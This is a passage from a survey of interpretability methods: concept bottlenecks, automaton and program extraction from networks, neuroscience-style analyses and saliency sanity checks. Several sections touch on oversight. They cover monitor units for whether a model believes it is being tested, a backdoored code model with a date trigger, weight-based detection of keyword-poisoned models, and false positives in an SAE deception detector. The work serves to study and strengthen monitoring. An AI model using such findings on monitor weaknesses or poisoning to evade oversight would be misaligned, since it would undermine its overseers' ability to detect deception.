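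These percentages count even tiny increases. With the first loss alone, the largest increase in each order averaged 0.0054, about a quarter of the harm done by correcting every concept in models trained without either loss. Adding the second loss cut this to 0.0004. The problem still matters because few people would check 50 concepts, so they would usually correct only some of them.

### Language models and oversight

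Most of this evidence comes from small image tasks. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used the bird photographs. They also point out that some systems built on language models have the same design. In these "typed decision models", a language model answers fixed multiple-choice questions, and a rule written by the developer turns the answers into a decision. For example, before an AI agent runs a command, the model might answer whether the command deletes files and whether the user asked for the deletion.

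If the rule uses only the chosen options, small differences in probability cannot affect the decision, and an untrained rule cannot learn to exploit the language model's mistakes. But the mistakes can still add up, as in one test by Skirzyński and colleagues, which checks a completed sudoku by asking whether each of its 27 rows, columns and blocks is valid. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the system will reject about 24% of valid boards. The bottleneck also doesn't make the language model that answers the questions any easier to interpret, only the decision based on its answers.

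The system is less capable because it can make only decisions that its developer anticipated. Writing free text through named concepts would be much harder, because the list would have to cover everything that affects the next word. Even for birds, a strict model with 22 concepts was less than 50% accurate. A designer would probably have to add unlabelled units, as Espinosa Zarlenga did, and an overseer could then no longer assume that the named concepts accounted for the output. Espinosa Zarlenga compares this with steering a language model by its SAE features, where researchers accept that the model contains much else and try to confine each concept to a known place.

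The main lesson for anyone who trains a model to expose labelled variables for oversight is that a unit's label does not guarantee its content. Suppose a developer trains a unit to indicate whether a model believes it is being tested. High accuracy on held-out examples would show that the unit contains this information, but not that it contains nothing else or that the rest of the network gets the information only from this unit. If the developer also trains the whole model on its final answers, this may reward using the unit to carry other useful information, as it did in the X-ray models.

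The image experiments suggest three checks. The developer can round the unit's value and see whether the model's behaviour changes, or train a small classifier to predict from the unit something that its label should not reveal. They can also set the unit to the correct value while leaving its neighbours alone, since an overseer will rarely correct everything at once. Each check can detect a problem with a unit, but passing all three doesn't prove that the unit has no problems.

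## Extracting rules, automata and programs

A concept bottleneck shows which concepts a decision depends on, but only if designers build it in from the start. Another line of research takes a trained network and tries to replace it with something people can read and run, such as a list of rules, a decision tree, an automaton or a program. This work began around 1990. Alignment researchers later adopted a similar goal through their work on circuits, because a complete account of how a circuit works would amount to a program. Extraction has mostly succeeded when the network had learned something a short program can express.

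### Rules and trees

In 1993 Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik published a method that derives rules from a network's weights. Suppose a unit becomes active when the sum of its weighted inputs exceeds 3.5, and it has three yes-or-no inputs with weights of 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0. Because the weights are similar, the method replaces each with their average, 2. The unit then becomes active when at least two of the three inputs are "yes", and the method extracts this as the rule. Towell and Shavlik designed it for networks that start out with approximate rules built into their weights. The weights of other networks may not fall into such neat groups.

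TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996, builds a decision tree from a network's outputs without using its weights. An ordinary tree learner runs short of examples as it splits the data into smaller groups, but TREPAN can generate new inputs for any branch and run the network to label them. It extends the tree first at the branch where the tree's output differs from the network's on the most inputs.

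Researchers judged such methods by three criteria. Fidelity is how often the rules give the same answer as the network, accuracy is how often they give the right answer, and comprehensibility is usually measured by the number of rules or the size of the decision tree. If a network is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a tree agrees with it on 95%, the tree's accuracy could be from 85% to 95%. An auditor needs fidelity most, because a tree that gives the right answer where the network gives the wrong one hides the network's mistake.

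### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each symbol. A finite automaton also moves from state to state as it processes symbols, but it has a fixed number of states, and it accepts or rejects the sequence according to the state it ends in. In the early 1990s C. Lee Giles, Christian Omlin and colleagues worked out how to turn a trained network into an automaton:

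1. Run the network on many strings and record the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Group similar hidden states into clusters, and treat each cluster as one state of the automaton.
3. For each cluster and symbol, record which cluster the network moves to next.
4. Merge any states that lead to the same answers whatever symbols follow.

For example, a network might have learned to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. If its hidden state is a single number, the string 10101 could produce these values:

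| Symbol | Start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Cluster | A | B | B | A | A | B |

A 1 switches the network between clusters A and B, and a 0 leaves it in the same cluster. A means the number of 1s so far is even, and B means it is odd. If the clustering had put 0.85 in a third cluster, that cluster would lead to the same answers as B after any further symbols, so step 4 would merge the two.

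The standard test uses seven simple languages of 0s and 1s that Masaru Tomita proposed in 1982. Language 4, for instance, consists of all strings without three 0s in a row. The correct automata have only three to six states. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained ten networks on each language and extracted automata from each network using 3 to 15 clusters. The share of correct automata ranged from 50 to 100% across the languages and averaged 75%. Many failures came from using too few clusters, since three clusters cannot produce an automaton with six states.

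The same group compared five types of recurrent network in a later paper, *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). They count a language as harder if accepted and rejected strings are about equally common and differ in fewer symbols. In language 5, which requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, changing any one symbol turns an accepted string into a rejected one. For most types of network, extraction became less successful as the languages got harder, and several types failed on the hardest. Networks that multiply the hidden state by the input gave the best results.

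These scores compare the automaton with the language, so they measure its accuracy, not its fidelity to the network. In the 2017 experiments, networks for language 4 that had made 40 or more passes through the training data classified short test strings perfectly but scored less than 0.01 out of 1 on strings of 200 symbols, while the automata extracted from them scored 1. The automata are therefore badly wrong as explanations of how those networks classify long strings. Wang and colleagues reasonably suggest that such automata could help networks handle long sequences.

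### The "Fool's gold" objection

John Kolen's 1994 paper "Fool's gold" had already raised a more basic objection. Hidden states are continuous, and two that start close together can move further apart with every input symbol. A clustering may merge them into one state even though the network will later behave differently depending on which one it was in. The extracted automaton may then reflect the clustering more than the network.

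Suppose a network counts ones by adding 0.01 to its hidden state for each, and we run it on strings with up to 100 ones and divide the hidden states into three clusters. The lowest cluster covers counts from 0 to 33, and another 1 moves the network out of it only when the count is 33. Wang and colleagues' procedure keeps only the most frequent transition for each cluster and symbol, so the extracted automaton would stay in its first state however many ones it received, while the network would move into the higher clusters.

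Wang and colleagues reply that with enough clusters they usually recovered the correct automaton, whatever random hidden state the network started from. This is good evidence for the networks they tested, because an automaton created by the clustering would be unlikely to match the correct one exactly. But this check requires knowing the correct automaton. Mike Casey replied more generally in 1996 by proving that a network which reliably performs a finite automaton's computation must organise its hidden states like those of the smallest such automaton. The theorem applies only if the network has learned such a computation, which is often what an investigator wants to find out.

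### Queries and counterexamples

In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav adapted L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, to extract automata from networks without relying on one fixed clustering. L* learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether a string belongs to the language (a membership query), which we can answer by running the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct (an equivalence query). If it isn't, the answer includes a counterexample, a string that the automaton and the network classify differently.

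For the odd-or-even network, membership queries show that the network classifies "1" and the empty string differently, so the automaton needs at least two states. L* appends further symbols, finds that two states explain all the answers so far, and proposes the automaton from the table. If the network misclassifies 111111, an equivalence query could return that string, and L* would add states to account for it. Every counterexample leads to at least one new state. So if the network behaves exactly like an automaton with n states, and every equivalence query gets a correct answer, L* finds the smallest such automaton after at most n − 1 counterexamples.

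Equivalence queries are difficult to answer. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav build a second, rougher automaton from clusters of hidden states and compare it with the one L* proposes. When the two disagree about a string, they run the network on it to see which is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample for L*. If the rougher one is wrong, its clusters are too coarse and need splitting. Every counterexample is therefore a real disagreement with the network, which makes the method useful for finding unexpected mistakes. Even when the search finds no more counterexamples, the automaton could still be wrong about other strings.

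Wang and colleagues point out that this method becomes very slow for languages with many symbols. L* must determine where each symbol leads from each state, so for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, typical of a language model, an automaton with only 1,000 states would require at least 100 million queries.

*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a recurrent language model and a probabilistic automaton assign the same weight to every string. The proof assumes numbers of unlimited precision, which let a single unit store any sequence of binary digits as one fraction, by dividing the first digit by 4, the second by 16 and so on. Two such stores are enough to run any computer program, so a general method for comparing networks with automata would also have to predict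 what arbitrary programs do, which is impossible.

Because real computers have limited precision, the comparison is possible in principle, but it is still difficult. A hidden state of 100 numbers with 16 bits each has 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible values. Marzouk and de la Higuera also report that even for networks whose outputs form valid probabilities, approximating the largest difference from an automaton over a finite set of strings is NP-hard. They note that this result extends to networks with finite precision.

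### From automata to programs

An automaton needs a separate state for everything it has to remember, so it is a clumsy way to describe arithmetic that a program can express in a few lines. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPS, a method that turns recurrent networks into Python. MIPS searches for the smallest network that can learn a task perfectly, clusters its hidden states, and checks whether the clusters form a regular grid. If they do, the network is probably storing whole numbers. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are 0.2 plus 1, 2, 4 and 5 times 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS then looks for short formulas that reproduce the transitions.

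In a network that adds binary numbers, Michaud and colleagues found four clusters of hidden states, which represented the output digit and the carry, and recovered the usual addition algorithm. Their method, MIPS, solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed to solve from examples. It failed when the hidden states were too noisy or when the network used continuous quantities, as in the task of finding the most common digit. The clustering step closely resembles the automaton extraction of the 1990s, which the paper does not cite.

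For transformers, researchers usually extract programs in some version of RASP, a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. Its operations correspond to a transformer's parts. "Select" chooses which positions to take information from, "aggregate" averages the information there, and other operations change the values at each position separately, as the transformer's perceptrons do. A program that finds the most common letter in "abbab" can select every position and average the letters. This gives 0.4 for "a" and 0.6 for "b", so the program outputs "b".

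In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, which compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. Circuit researchers can test their methods on these models because they know in advance which mechanism those methods should find. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes collections of 121 and 86 such programs, and a way to make the compiled weights look more like trained ones. One of Tracr's creators, János Kramár, later improved attribution patching, so RASP is a clear case of an outside result that the alignment-focused community has absorbed.

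Another approach is to train a transformer with parts so restricted that it translates directly into code. Friedman and colleagues did this in 2023 with Transformer Programs, and Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to numerical tasks in *Weights to Code*. In their Discrete Transformer, each attention head learns to copy one value from one position, and each small perceptron typically combines two values. To test whether two binary digits x and y differ, the model learned a calculation that simplifies to x + y − 2xy. Another model normally found the larger of two numbers by arithmetic, but it learned to use attention instead when trained without perceptrons. The extracted program therefore depends on the architecture as well as the task, and an ordinary transformer may solve the task differently.

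Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract programs from ordinary transformers with one to four layers. They prove that they can rewrite such a model exactly as a RASP-like program if its rescaling steps are linear, which was nearly true of most models that worked on longer inputs. The program can be enormous at first because it describes every route that information can take through the layers. They then remove the parts that have little effect on the output and replace learned matrices with simple operations where possible. For one four-layer model that finds the most common letter, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three. The program for a one-layer model trained on the same task also shrank to three lines, from 56.

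They trained the models on inputs of fewer than 50 symbols and then tested them on inputs of up to 150. Where a model still worked on the longer inputs, they could usually extract a program, and where it didn't, they never could:

| Method | Networks | Programs recovered | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPS | Small recurrent networks | 32 of 62 tasks | Always gives the right answer |
| Discrete Transformer | Transformers with restricted parts | 20 of 24 whole-number tasks | Accuracy of 1.00 on test data |
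| Huang and colleagues | Ordinary small transformers that coped with longer inputs | 17 of 22 tasks | Same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs |
| Huang and colleagues | Ordinary small transformers that did not | 0 of 6 tasks | The same |

Only Huang and colleagues test fidelity directly, and they accept programs that differ from the model on up to 10% of inputs. They suggest that models which fail on longer inputs rely on heuristics that no short program can express. This is plausible, since extraction failed for some of these models even on inputs of the training length. It is also discouraging, because auditors most need explanations of the models that generalise badly.

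### Whether explaining a circuit is program synthesis

Critics of circuit research also use this literature to argue that we should not expect its success on simple tasks to carry over to larger models. To explain a circuit, a researcher has to propose a mechanism and then test it. Proposing one from the network's behaviour is a form of program synthesis, the search for a program that fits given examples, and proposing one from its weights is like translating between programming languages. Both are hard to automate at scale. Published explanations mostly cover tasks such as modular addition, which a person can easily program without deep learning.

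The comparison is useful, but access to the weights changes the problem. Huang and colleagues could derive a correct program directly from the model, so they didn't have to search for one. The hard part was making it short, which is possible only if a short program exists. Circuit researchers also don't always need a complete program. Knowing that one attention head copies the wrong name, for example, may let them predict an error without explaining the rest of the model.

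Defenders reply that toy problems have often led scientists to theories that work on real ones. Induction heads, the pairs of attention heads that continue a repeated sequence, are one example. Researchers worked out the mechanism in small attention-only models and then found it in larger language models. Huang and colleagues' method recovered the same mechanism automatically from a model that had learned to copy strings.

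The critics answer that toy research should eventually produce tools that compete on practical problems, and one mechanism that carried over does not settle whether it will. The published success rates don't settle this either, because researchers chose tasks that suited their methods. Michaud and colleagues dropped tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly, and Zhang, Bi and colleagues dropped tasks whose rules their formula search could not express. These choices were reasonable for developing a method, but they make the results a poor guide to how often networks contain short programs.

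### AI systems that write and check programs

AI systems can now do much of the work of proposing programs. Reverse engineers of ordinary software face a similar task when they have only a program's compiled form. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) found that three AI agents understood two such programs about as well as the best human experts, and finished four to seven times faster. *Reveree* (2026) found that on harder programs, agents recovered the structure but failed to work out what the program did, and giving them more time or effort rarely helped.

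*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell from the weights of small networks what they do, and could write the weights of new ones. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) then asked Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to translate a network that plays the video game Breakout into Python. Both models could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Each produced a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, one in about four minutes and the other in about six.

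This network was unusually easy to translate because Astra itself had written it, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. Goworek and colleagues also trained networks in the normal way on three other games. From these, Astra worked out where objects appeared on the board but mostly missed the rules. In Whac-A-Mole, it inferred that the player caught moles by stepping on them, when the player had to stand still to hit them. Astra had no tools in this test, which may partly explain the difference between the two results. A better comparison would also have Astra translate the trained networks into Python.

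Goworek and colleagues also had Astra write networks to recognise handwritten digits without seeing the images. These networks averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 82% for choosing the digit whose average image is closest, and 97% for a trained network of the same size. Astra's failure to write a good program here supports the critics' view that people use deep learning mainly where nobody can write one.

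AI systems may make it less important for people to be able to understand an extracted program. Nobody could follow a million-line program, but an AI system could search it for a condition that depends on the date, like the trigger in Hubinger and colleagues' code-writing model. AI systems can also help prove properties of programs. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to show that their extracted addition program works for all binary numbers, not only the ones they tested. But such a proof applies to the network only if the network and the program agree, and establishing that takes as much work as the proofs about circuits described earlier.

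Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could audit language models from their weights, without running any code. They trained small models with 190 million parameters to write gibberish after a secret keyword, and asked Astra which of two models was poisoned. It chose correctly in all 10 runs when the poisoned examples were spread throughout training. When they appeared only at the end, it was right in 7 of 10, which could easily be luck. It never identified the keyword, which any faithful program for the poisoned model would have to contain.

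## Methods borrowed from neuroscience

Neuroscientists cannot assume that the brain runs anything like a short program, so they damage parts of it, compare its activity across stimuli and look for regions that respond to one kind of task. Researchers can run the same experiments on neural networks more easily and precisely, but the results are often hard to interpret. Jonas and Kording showed this in "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (2017) by trying the methods on a computer chip.

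### Lesions and double dissociation

A lesion is damage to part of a brain. The equivalent in a neural network is an ablation. A researcher sets some units to zero, or to values from another run, and measures what the model can no longer do. Suppose that ablating part A lowers a model's arithmetic score from 90% to 50% and leaves its grammar score unchanged. Part A may be specialised for arithmetic, or arithmetic may be more fragile than grammar, so that any damage would harm it first. To rule out fragility, we need a part B whose ablation harms grammar and spares arithmetic. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. It shows that the two tasks depend on partly different components, but not how those components work.

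In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks from four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain. For each task, they wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", and used attribution patching to find the 0.1% of neurons that matter most. They then replaced those neurons' activations with values from the other prompt in each pair and tested the model on the other tasks.

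| Neurons replaced | Accuracy lost in the same domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Fragility cannot explain this, because the damage was selective in every domain. Shared vocabulary is also unlikely to explain it, because GPT-2, which can represent the meanings of the words but fails the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else. But the domains are not compact modules. Two tasks in the same domain shared an average of only 12.9% of their top neurons, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

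An earlier study of smaller models gave a less clear answer. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) identified circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five tested its use, such as recalling a country's capital. The median overlap between two circuits for form was 0.15 (where 1 means identical), hardly more than the 0.11 between a circuit for form and one for use. Yet circuits for either kind of task performed other tasks of the same kind better than tasks of the other kind. Whether a model counts as modular therefore depends partly on whether we measure how much its circuits overlap or how well they perform other tasks.

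### Localising a function

To find a person's language areas, neuroscientists scan the brain while the person reads sentences and then lists of non-words, and pick the regions that respond most strongly to the sentences. This procedure is called a functional localiser. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, adapted it to language models:

1. Give the model 240 sentences of 12 words each and 240 strings of 12 non-words.
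2. Record the activations after every layer. In Llama 3 8B, this gives 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units.
3. For each unit, calculate a t-value, which is the difference between its average responses to sentences and non-words, divided by the uncertainty in that difference.
4. Keep the 1% of units with the highest t-values, about 1,310 in this case.

With these units set to zero, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool". It still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when the same number of random units were set to zero instead. Across ten models, removing only 0.125% of units had a large effect on language tests (0.8 standard deviations, against 0.1 for random units).

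This is not a double dissociation, because a model that cannot process language cannot read an arithmetic question either, as AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge. They also tried localisers for reasoning, which compare hard and easy arithmetic, and for theory of mind, which compare stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. They found specialised units for reasoning in only three of the ten models, and for theory of mind in only four.

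Hanna and colleagues object that the "language units" may be outliers, neurons with activations up to 20 times larger than their neighbours'. They argue that such neurons are easy to pick out by their activity, and that setting them to zero severely damages a model whatever their function. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves its t-value unchanged, which weakens the first point. The second point still holds, because the random units used for comparison were not chosen to have equally large activations.

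The localisers for reasoning did worse in a larger follow-up. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Ablating the selected units hurt performance no more than ablating random ones. On mathematics problems, ablating the *least* active units hurt performance most. On theory-of-mind tasks, ablating the units selected for mathematics hurt performance more than ablating those selected for theory of mind. A localiser finds units that respond during a task, which need not be the units the task depends on. Han and colleagues instead selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, which may be why they found clear divisions between types of reasoning.

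### Comparing representations

Localisers search for units with a particular function. Representational similarity analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, instead measures how similar a system's responses to different stimuli are to each other, then compares that pattern with another system's for the same stimuli. It doesn't require matching individual units, so it can compare a network with a brain, or two networks of different sizes.

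Suppose network A has two units, with activations of (0, 0) for a cat, (3, 0) for a dog and (0, 4) for a car. Network B has one unit, with activations of 1, 0 and 6. We calculate the distance between each pair of stimuli within each network:

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 3 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 4 | 5 |
| Dog and car | 5 | 6 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.94, so the networks arrange the stimuli similarly. With only three pairs of stimuli, a correlation this high could easily be luck, but 100 stimuli would give 4,950 pairs.

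Two networks can have similar arrangements without performing similar computations, or the reverse. If network A gains a third unit that equals 10 for the cat and 0 otherwise, and no later layer uses it, the correlation drops from 0.94 to −0.62, although A's output does not change.

Trained networks have a less extreme version of this problem. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found in 2024 that networks represent simple features much more strongly than complex ones, even when they compute both equally well. In a 2025 paper on "representation biases", they showed that this imbalance can distort similarity analysis and principal component analysis. Their extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Someone who recorded the computer's activity would see little sign of the quantities it was computing.

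### Population dynamics

Neuroscientists also treat the activity of a whole population of neurons as a single point that moves through a space with one dimension per neuron. David Sussillo and Omri Barak applied this idea to recurrent networks in 2013. Let F be the rule that updates such a network's hidden state h. With the input x held constant, an optimiser can search for fixed points, the states that the rule leaves unchanged, by minimising

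‖F(h, x) − h‖².

Close to a fixed point, the rule is nearly linear, so we can calculate whether a small disturbance will grow, fade or persist.

For example, a single unit with the rule "new h = tanh(2h)" has fixed points at 0 and at about 0.96 and −0.96. At each step, a small disturbance doubles near 0 and shrinks to about a sixth of its size near the other two points. A state of 0.1 therefore moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and eventually 0.96, and a state of −0.1 eventually reaches −0.96. The unit can store one bit, and its two stable points correspond to the states of an automaton.

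In the same year, Valerio Mante, Sussillo and colleagues studied monkeys that had to judge either the colour or the motion of a cloud of dots, depending on a cue. Activity in the prefrontal cortex contained information about both, including the one the monkey was ignoring. The activations of a recurrent network trained on the task did too. The network added up evidence by moving its state along a line of fixed points, and the cue determined which kind of evidence moved the state along that line. A probe could have read the colour from the network's activations on trials where colour had no effect on the choice.

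Fixed-point analysis suits networks that apply one rule repeatedly. An ordinary transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, so it has no single rule whose fixed points we could look for.

### A chip studied like a brain

Nobody knows how the brain works well enough to check whether these methods give correct answers. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated its 3,510 transistors as it started the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

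| Analysis | Result | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering the wiring diagram | Several apparent types of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Forcing one transistor at a time to stay on | 1,560 transistors stopped every game, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped one | Transistors perform small steps, such as part of an addition, and none is specific to a game |
| Relating each transistor's activity to pixel brightness | Some transistors were strongly "tuned" to brightness | The tuned examples did not directly control brightness |
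| Correlating transistors | Weak correlations between pairs but strong ones across the chip, as in brains | This revealed nothing about function |
| Averaging activity by area | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one area's past helps predict another's future | Some real connections, such as from the registers to the accumulator | It also linked two independent parts, and missed a real connection in Pitfall |
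| Non-negative matrix factorisation | Components that matched the clock and the read-write signal | This did not explain how the chip processes information |

An engineering student learns that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and then, for example, adds two stored numbers. None of the analyses recovered anything like this account. More data would not have helped, since Jonas and Kording already had the state of every transistor at every moment. ICE and CRAFT also use the last method in the table, to extract concepts from image classifiers.

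MI researchers can reply that networks allow interventions that brains do not. Hanna and colleagues point out that causal evidence about human brains comes mainly from accidental damage or from magnetic stimulation, which is imprecise. In a network, a researcher can set any activation to any value and rerun the same input. But Jonas and Kording could also manipulate every transistor in their simulation, so access alone is not enough to understand a system.

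Jonas and Kording thought that their lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running, because starting a game involves many operations at once. Activation patching with matched prompts comes close to this control, since switching between "86 + 15" and "86 + 16" changes only one number. The chip study is therefore a stronger objection to ablating units and measuring scores on a broad benchmark than to careful patching. Jonas and Kording also recommended testing methods on systems with known workings, as circuit researchers now do with Tracr's compiled transformers.

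### Selective units and important units

Neuroscientists traditionally describe a neuron by what it responds to, and many studies of networks do the same. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether units that respond mainly to one class of image matter more than others. They measured selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

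where μ_max is a unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 8 for dogs and 2 for everything else scores 0.6.

They then set each unit to zero and measured how much performance fell. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and this drop was 0.095 in a network that classifies digits and −0.428 in one that classifies small photographs, mostly because of the second network's early layers. They concluded that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading, but noted that they had studied selectivity only for classes, not for simpler features.

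Part of the explanation is that they averaged the harm over all classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing a unit selective for beds badly damaged recognition of bed-related classes but hardly changed overall accuracy. In a test with 1,000 classes, losing 50 percentage points on one class lowers the average by only 0.05 points.

Redundancy is another problem for tests of single units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided it by adding a term to the training loss that discourages selectivity in all units. They could reduce selectivity in one network by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2%. In another network, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. They also checked that selectivity had not moved from single units to combinations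 of units. So networks can classify images well without selective units, though this does not show that the selective units in an ordinary network do nothing. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important for learning during the first passes through the data.

In language models, the importance of a single neuron may be too small to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) scored neurons on two halves of the same data. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.059 for single neurons, 0.367 for groups of 30 and 0.781 for groups of 100. If a neuron's measured importance is mostly noise, no property of the neuron, including its selectivity, will predict it.

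Ablating a group of neurons can have a large effect. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) identified 2,672 neurons in the small model Pythia-160M, 7% of its MLP neurons, that had counterparts in GPT-2. Removing them harmed the model's predictions far more than removing the same number of other neurons from the same layers. Researchers can also ablate a direction, which removes a feature from every unit that carries it. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends this after finding, in a specially designed language model, that ablating the single unit for a grammatical distinction had almost no effect.

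### Sparse coding and mixed selectivity

SAEs come from an attempt to explain selective neurons in the visual cortex. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of small image patterns from which they could reconstruct any patch of a natural photograph by adding together only a few. They minimised the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the coefficients, which is essentially what an SAE does with activations in place of pixels. The resulting patterns were short edges at various angles, like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Barez and colleagues trace the method from there through work in 2000, 2006 and 2011 to the SAEs that researchers now train on language models.

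Two of the original arguments for sparse coding do not apply to language models. Olshausen and Field could compare their patterns with recordings from real cells, but nobody has an independent record of a language model's features. Sparse activity also saves the brain energy, because firing neurons uses a lot of it, whereas Han and colleagues note that nothing in a language model's training penalises the number of active neurons. The case for sparsity in SAEs rests on the assumption that only a few of the many possible concepts are relevant to any piece of text.

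Neuroscientists also know of many neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues argued in 2013 that this "mixed selectivity" is useful. For example, an animal might need to act only when exactly one of two signals, x and y, is present. No weighted sum of x and y gives the right answer, but with a third neuron that responds only when both are present (xy), the sum x + y − 2xy does. Mixing the signals adds a dimension that makes the decision easy to read out.

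Superposition also makes neurons respond to several things, but for nearly the opposite reason, a shortage of dimensions. A network can store three features in two dimensions by pointing them 120 degrees apart, but whenever one is fully active, the readings for the other two are off by −½. This works if the features are rarely active together. Under mixed selectivity, by contrast, the combination xy is part of the computation, so an SAE that recovered only x and y would miss an essential step.

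### From representation to computation

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain a system: the problem it solves, the representations and algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. Two networks might both add numbers, one by carrying digits and the other by combining remembered answers. They would be solving the same problem with different algorithms. Han and colleagues found the neurons that matter for arithmetic, which is a result about the third level and doesn't show which algorithm the network uses.

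Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, argue that MI also combines two aims within Marr's middle level. Researchers use probes and SAEs to study what a model represents, and circuits to study what it does with those representations. An answer to one question is easily mistaken for an answer to the other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found "activity" in a dead fish, gives the example of researchers who read a concept from a network's activations and report this as evidence that the network computes it. This does not follow, because a network can carry information it is not using, as Mante and colleagues' network did with colour.

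A related mistake, which neuroscientists call reverse inference, is to conclude from activity in a brain region that a person is engaged in a particular mental process. The region may be active for many other reasons. Suppose an SAE feature is active in 80% of a model's deceptive answers and 5% of its honest ones, and 1% of its answers are deceptive. Out of 10,000 answers, the feature will be active in 80 deceptive ones and 495 honest ones. If an auditor labels an answer deceptive whenever the feature is active, 86% of the answers they label deceptive will be honest, even though the feature is much more likely to be active in a deceptive answer than in an honest one.

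One safeguard is to check whether methods with different weaknesses agree. A probe can show that the model contains some information, an ablation can show that the model needs it, and patching can show that changing it alters the answer in the expected way. Agreement counts for less if all three tests use the same direction in activation space, because they share any mistake about what that direction represents. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that causal tests can support several incompatible explanations, since a network may have more than one pathway sufficient for a behaviour. It recommends more targeted interventions, such as blocking one pathway while testing another.

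## Testing explanations on randomised networks and on people

Jonas and Kording tested neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers already understood. An easier check is to apply a method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the explanation looks as good as it does for the trained network, it cannot be about what the network learned. XAI researchers made this check well known in 2018 by applying it to saliency maps, and it has since produced awkward results for probes, SAEs and causal methods. XAI researchers have also tested in experiments whether explanations help the people who read them.

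### Saliency maps and edge detectors

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. After each step they recalculated the saliency map and compared it with the original. In a second test they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

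| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changed |
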